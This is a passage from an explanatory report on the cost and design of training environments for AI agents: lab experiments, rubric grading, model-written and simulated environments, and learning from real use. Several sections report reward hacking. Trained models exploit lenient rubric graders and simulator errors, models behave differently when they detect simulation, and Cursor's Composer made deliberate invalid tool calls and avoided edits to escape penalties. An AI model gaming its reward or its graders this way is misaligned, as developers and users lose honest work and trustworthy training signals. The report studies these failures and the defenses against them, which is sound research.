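The laboratory task costs between 67 and 1,000 times as much as the software task. The AI research project is not as cheap as it looks, because each attempt is a long series of experiments. But most of its cost is for model use, which gets cheaper when token prices fall, unlike chemicals and laboratory space.

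Failed experiments add to the cost. If one experiment in five fails because of contamination or a jammed robot, the developer has to pay $40,000 for 80 experiments to get 64 usable results. If each experiment takes three days, 100 updates take 300 days, even when the laboratory runs all the experiments for each update in parallel.

A large AI company could still afford this. One pass through 1,000 tasks would cost $32 million, about half a percent of what Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Finding a laboratory with enough capacity would be harder, because the 64,000 experiments would take 640 days at 100 a day. The company would also have to pay again for the next model, which would propose different experiments. A programming environment can grade new attempts for years at almost no extra cost.

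Smaller groups help most when the agent is already fairly good. With groups of eight, a task costs $4,000. At a pass rate of 25%, the developer pays about $4,400 for each group that contains both successes and failures, compared with $32,000 for groups of 64. At a pass rate of 2%, most groups of eight contain no success, so each group with both outcomes costs about $27,000, compared with $44,000 for groups of 64. Such a group of eight usually contains only one success, so the model has less to learn from.

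Many experiments give a measurement, such as the amount of protein produced, instead of a pass or fail. This avoids the problem of groups in which every attempt gets the same score, because measurements are rarely identical. But if eight proposals are equally good, their scores differ only through measurement error. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so it turns this noise into rewards and penalties as large as those for real differences. Repeating each measurement makes real differences easier to detect, but measuring everything three times triples the cost.

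Simulators can save more money. An agent could make 64 attempts in a simulator and send the best four to the laboratory, for $2,000. But the simulator may give a good proposal a low score because it leaves out something important, such as how a molecule behaves inside a living cell. If the developer also rewards the agent for simulated attempts, the agent can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Comparing the simulator's predictions with the four laboratory results would expose some of these errors, but only for the kinds of proposals the simulator already scores highly.

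A developer can also score an agent's steps before the final result arrives, as Kourabi and Patel suggest. The test in *ReplicatorBench* (2026) divides 39 social-science replications into 3,128 checkpoints, or about 80 each. But these scores, like other partial credit, can reward work that never establishes the result. GPT-6 Astra's scores on *PAPERBENCHX* suggest how large that problem could be.

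### What scientists measured and never shared

Because experiments are expensive, models should learn as much as possible from those that scientists have already done. But Kourabi and Patel point out that published results often disagree even on basic questions, and that papers don't always give every condition of an experiment. A model trained on two conflicting papers can't distinguish an error in one of them from a slight difference in what the laboratories did.

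Scientists also publish few of their failures. Suppose a chemist tries 50 sets of conditions for a reaction and reports the three that worked. A model can imitate those three, but it has no record of the 47 failures that would show which conditions mattered. An automated laboratory can record all 50 in the same format, including the temperature and the supplier of each chemical. Companies such as Medra could therefore be useful even if nobody connects a model directly to their robots.

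Drug companies already have large private collections of experimental results. Kourabi and Patel expect them to form more partnerships with AI companies, because AI companies lack this data and drug companies struggle to attract people who can train models on it. But a drug company has little reason to share data that would also help its competitors, so each partnership may benefit only one model.

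The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures measured by laboratories, shows how valuable shared data can be. It held about 170,000 structures when Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's structure. Determining that many structures at $500 each would cost $85 million, and the actual cost per structure is usually far higher. AlphaFold learned from these known structures without practicing in an environment. One of the best-known successes of AI in science therefore depended on decades of shared measurements, which counts against the idea that sciences where AI progress lags mainly need reinforcement-learning environments.

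Few other properties have an archive like this. The ether0 dataset included 1,663 problems on receptor binding and only 342 on lethal doses. An archive also can't be used to grade a molecule that nobody has made, so an agent that designs drugs will eventually need a laboratory.

### Faster experiments or better choices

Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of ten experiments, at $500 per experiment and three days per round. The project costs $100,000 and takes 60 days. Robots that work twice as fast cut the time to 30 days, but the cost of materials stays the same. An agent that chooses its experiments twice as well needs ten rounds, which take 30 days and cost $50,000. For a single project, better choices therefore help more than an equal improvement in speed.

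Judging by TasteVal, models are also getting better at this quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. An agent that can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. More thinking between experiments may help too. When Claude Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens or wait for the current experiment to finish before it could go idle, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the data are also consistent with no improvement. This raised the total cost by 53%, but the increase would be proportionally smaller in a laboratory, where experiments account for more of the cost.

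Training a model, unlike finishing a project, takes many graded attempts even when the agent chooses its experiments well, and better choices don't make cells grow faster or shorten a drug trial. Developers who want to train on physical results therefore need faster and cheaper experiments. They can instead train agents on AI research and simulations, where experiments are cheap, and rely on the skills transferring to physical experiments. Faraday's results are encouraging, but nobody has shown that this kind of practice helps an agent work with living cells.

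Laboratory capacity will also matter more as ideas become plentiful. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a research area and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had written more theory in five areas than the two researchers could review. The researchers estimate that a full review would take months. In a sixth area that needed laboratory work, the agents could only propose experiments, and nobody had run them.

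## Substitutes for hand-built environments

Experts' time, hospital records and laboratory capacity are scarce, so developers look for ways to train agents with less of them. A language model can grade an agent's work by an expert's criteria, write an environment's code, or simulate the environment. Developers can also skip the environment and train on what people do with an agent they already use. These methods need much less human work than a hand-built environment, but they introduce their own errors.

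### Turning an expert's judgment into a score

An expert can't grade every rollout, but can write down once what a good answer contains. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A strong model read each question with a reference answer and wrote a rubric, usually of seven or eight criteria. It labeled each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In the simpler version of the method, a second model, GPT-4o mini, then decided which criteria each response met, and the reward was the weighted share:

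r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. Suppose response A recommends 150 units and explains the risk, without any arithmetic. Response B calculates 780, cites the patient's test results, calls his condition severe and recommends the full dose.

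| Criterion, shortened | Weight | A | B, strict grader | B, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780, then adjusts for safety | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Says the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
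| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Doesn't ignore the risk of rapid correction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward (sum divided by 5.3) | | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The lenient grader marks two criteria as met when B only half meets them. This is enough to rank a dangerous dose above a safe one, so training would favor the dangerous answer.

The method still worked better than asking the grader for an overall mark without a rubric. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms. In that version the grader read the rubric but gave a single mark from 1 to 10, with no fixed weights.

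In a smaller experiment, training without a rubric gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Model-written rubrics raised the score to 32.0% when the model had no reference answers and to 35.9% when it had them. Human-written rubrics gave a similar score of 34.8%. Experts may therefore only need to supply good answers, which a model can turn into criteria.

However, GPT-4o mini was the grader in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. The improvement on a multiple-choice science test is smaller, up to 7%, but doesn't have this problem.

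A company can also start from very few expert judgments. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model at the investment firm Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and this feedback became a rubric of four weighted criteria. With a pass/fail reward, only 6.5% of groups of rewrites had any difference in score that the model could learn from. Combining the rubric with a graded measure of the search results raised this to 44%, but search quality improved by at most 6% to 7%. The experiment used public questions with known answers instead of Vanguard's own documents, so it doesn't show that 100 judgments are enough for real financial work.

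### How training exploits a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined what happens as training continues. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, as Gunjal and colleagues do, trained models on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong grader. They then had a panel of three leading models regrade the responses. The panel can make mistakes, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

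Before training, GPT-4o mini, the weak grader, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. It wrongly accepted 10% and wrongly rejected 7%. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

These rates became much worse during training with the weak grader. At each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the grader had newly begun to accept. In medicine, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. A grader's error rate on ordinary responses can therefore badly understate its error rate in training, because training pushes the model toward responses that the grader gets wrong.

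On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak grader's scores kept rising, so they didn't show the decline. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example, when it only implied a claim, or when it was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

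A better grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After a model's medical training with the strong grader, panel members preferred its response on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. An expert can list the facts an answer needs, but not every false or pointless statement it might add. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix this. The judges that worked without a rubric were also models, so human experts might have been less critical.

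Graders also have biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers, flattery and answers containing claims of their own quality.

Researchers have proposed several defenses against rubric exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step, so the rubric keeps changing during training. It also tests for exploitation by checking whether the training grader's scores rise while a stronger grader's scores fall, which a constant bias in either grader couldn't cause. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training begins.

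Another option is to combine rubrics with answers that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project in which the combination did better than either method alone. In a related experiment that used a reward model instead of rubrics, Yin and colleagues switched the mathematics half of a mixed training set to an answer check. The MATH500 score rose from 78.6% to 81.0%, but the AlpacaEval score fell from 54.0% to 46.5%.

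### Environments that models write

A rubric supplies a grader but no place to practice. Models can supply that too, by writing the environment as a program. To make a returns desk for an online shop, a typical system works like this:

1. A model writes a database of customers, orders and payments and fills it with invented records.
2. It writes the tools, such as functions that look up an order or issue a refund.
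3. It writes a task and a solution, which determines what the database should contain afterward.
4. It writes a check that compares the agent's final database with that result.
5. The developer runs everything and discards tasks whose check rejects the stored solution or accepts an untouched database.

*Agent-World* used a similar pipeline, and *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) lists three more systems that generate code and local databases. Their environments can cover almost any topic, so an agent may spend most of its practice on things it already does well.

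*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) generates environments that target an agent's particular weaknesses. The agent first attempts tasks in the environment where it needs to improve. A second agent compares the successful attempts with the failed ones and lists the abilities the first agent seems to lack. An ability stays on the list only if it is missing in at least 10% of the failures and much more often in failures than in successes. In customer service, four abilities remained: finding the right entry in structured data, finishing every step, checking conditions before acting, and calling tools precisely.

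For each ability, a model writes an environment in which an agent is unlikely to succeed without that ability. The environment keeps the original tools and rules but has new customers and records. Kang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small add-on to the agent's weights for each ability, then trained a switch that chooses among the add-ons as the agent writes.

| Model and test | Before | Best other method | TRACE |
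|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, customer service (τ²-bench) | 32.9% | 39.6% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, code repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 26.0% | 32.6% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, customer service | 50.0% | 53.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, code repair | 68.0% | 70.4% | 73.2% |

Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, reached only 37.8% when trained directly in the customer-service environment, so the generated practice was more useful than the original environment. The code-repair results are especially convincing because the diagnosis used tasks from a separate collection, SWE-smith. TRACE roughly doubled the odds of success for Qwen3-30B but raised them by only 30% to 45% for the stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

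TRACE also needs an existing environment in which the agent can try the work, and a grader that separates the agent's successes from its failures. Customer service and code repair already had both. In a domain without them, someone would have to build the first good environment before TRACE could produce more.

### What a model can know about a place it has never seen

A model can write a simulated returns desk using published refund policies, software manuals and customers' complaints on the web. It can write a plausible clinic using treatment guidelines and the public standard for medical records. These sources are enough to simulate a lot of routine work, because much of it follows written rules.

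The model has no information about what nobody has published, such as the exceptions a shop makes for regular customers. Nurses in one ward, for example, may record a refused dose in a comment because the proper field is awkward to reach. The model may predict that such habits exist, but it can't predict how common they are or which ones apply in a particular place.

Running the code won't reveal these mistakes. Suppose the model assumes that refunds always go back to the card, while the real shop gives store credit after 30 days. The model writes the rule, the solution and the check from the same assumption, so the solution passes the check. A survey by Li and colleagues found that researchers have good methods for testing whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less on testing whether it resembles the real thing. To find these mistakes, someone who knows the work has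 to review the environment, or the developer has to compare it with real records.

Model-written environments often have internal flaws too, as in the command-line collection that Yao and colleagues screened.

### When a model plays the environment

A developer can also replace the program with a language model that writes what a computer would have displayed in response to each of the agent's commands. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) used this method for reinforcement learning without a working copy of the software. *Democratizing Tool Learning* used one free model with 8 billion weights to write the tasks, simulate the user and the tools, and grade the result. This is very cheap, but because the same model simulates and grades, the grader is likely to repeat the simulator's errors.

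The most ambitious simulator is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. It covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, code repositories and phones. The team trained it on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what the environment returns after each action.

A simulator can create situations that are awkward to set up on a real machine. In one of the team's examples, the simulated computer has only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so an installation downloads normally but fails while unpacking. The simulator can also hold back part of a search result, so the agent has to keep looking. The team reports that agents trained with such planned difficulties did better than agents trained only in real environments.

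Those 10 million interactions came largely from working environments, so the simulator extends an existing supply. It also represents screens as text, so an agent gets no practice interpreting images.

Skills learned in simulation can carry over to real software. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) trained agents in simulated websites and phone apps, then tested them on WebArena and AndroidWorld, which run real programs. Even an agent trained without any exposure to the test environments improved a lot. An agent with limited exposure to them, built on a model with only 8 billion parameters, matched Google's Gemini Pro on WebArena.

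Websites and phone apps are relatively easy for a model to simulate because its training data describes thousands of similar ones. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests simulators by giving them the environment's current state and the code of the tool the agent is using. It warns that good results under these conditions don't show how well a model would simulate a place with unwritten rules. A hospital or an accounts department, for example, has no code that describes how its staff behave.

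### Simulated customers and real ones

People are harder to imitate than software. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played airline passengers and shoppers in 165 customer-service tasks, keeping the agent the same.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who were easier to help. A person might write only that she needs to return something, while a simulator often gave a name, an email address and an order number in its first message. People wrote something very short in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as a simulated customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and people in 15%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found simulated users more polite than people.

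More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how real people behave, some of its behavior became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall.

The automatic grader's scores also differed from the customers' judgments. Like the graders in many of these environments, it compared the final database with a stored answer. The customers thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations the grader failed, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the grader passed. Their judgments can be wrong, since a person who gets a refund against the rules will probably be satisfied. They were also playing a role, with none of their own money at stake. But with a difference this large, an agent trained on the grader's scores might not become much better from a customer's point of view.

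This study tested a finished agent and didn't train one with simulated customers, but such training can work. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, which trained agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning, and reports that the gains held up in tests with real people. Agents can therefore learn something useful from unrealistic simulated customers, but only tests with real people can show how much. Patients may be even harder to simulate because many are frightened or can't describe what they feel.

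Agents may also recognize that an environment is simulated. Federico Cassano of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes detect this and try tricks that they don't use with customers.

### Learning from people who use the agent

Cursor avoids part of this problem by training on real use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

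They explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version, collects responses and is ready for the next update within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, so most of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions.

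Collecting this signal takes very little engineering. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a version for an open-source editor. It records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

Cursor now does something similar with Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming requests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are small gains over a model that had already trained in simulated environments.

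Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

Real use provides a noisy training signal. A user normally sees one response to a request, so the developer can't compare 64 attempts from the same starting point. Jackson and colleagues need billions of tokens for each update. Acceptance is also only a rough sign of quality, because a programmer may keep code that contains a hidden bug.

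Software products can tolerate this noise because they have so many users. If an update took 100,000 responses, Cursor's Tab model would receive that many requests in about 22 seconds, while a hospital with 1,000 consultations a day would need 100 days. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but a patient's recovery may take months to judge. A bad code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, so Cursor can try a new model on its customers several times a day. A hospital can't experiment with prescriptions this way, and it would need permission to use patient records for training.

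A laboratory has fewer privacy problems but runs too few experiments. If a chemist accepts an agent's proposal, that shows only that the proposal looked sensible, and someone still has to run the reaction to find out whether it works.

### Where each method removes the bottleneck

| Method | How grading goes wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | Graders accept half-met criteria, and rubrics omit faults | Expert answers, and a model to grade every rollout |
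| Model-written environments | The check can be exact but test a mistaken idea of the job | Computing, and people who know the work to review it |
| Simulation by a model | The simulator gets facts wrong or makes people too easy to deal with | A model call for every action, and real recordings for a good simulator |
| Learning from use | Users accept bad work or reject good work | A product that many people already use |

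In business operations, model-written environments can remove the bottleneck for tasks with written rules and a definite result, such as processing a standard refund. Rubrics make it practical to grade memos and reports, but the bottleneck becomes finding experts who can spot the rubric's gaps. With simulated customers, it becomes testing with real ones. Only learning from use can capture unwritten rules, because the records show when a manager overruled the agent. But a company must first trust the agent with the work and let the developer train on the results.

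In medicine, model-written environments could remove the bottleneck for routine tasks in the record system. For written advice and interviews, rubrics and simulated patients let doctors check the criteria and the cases instead of grading every attempt. None of the four methods solves the problem of choosing treatments, because data from use, like old records, covers only the treatment each patient received.

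In science, models can write many more data-analysis tasks whose answers a program can compute, and rubrics can grade replications that run on a computer. But for physical experiments, a language model simulating the laboratory can return only its predictions, so the agent would learn the model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Learning from use would give the agent real results, but only as fast as the laboratory can produce them.
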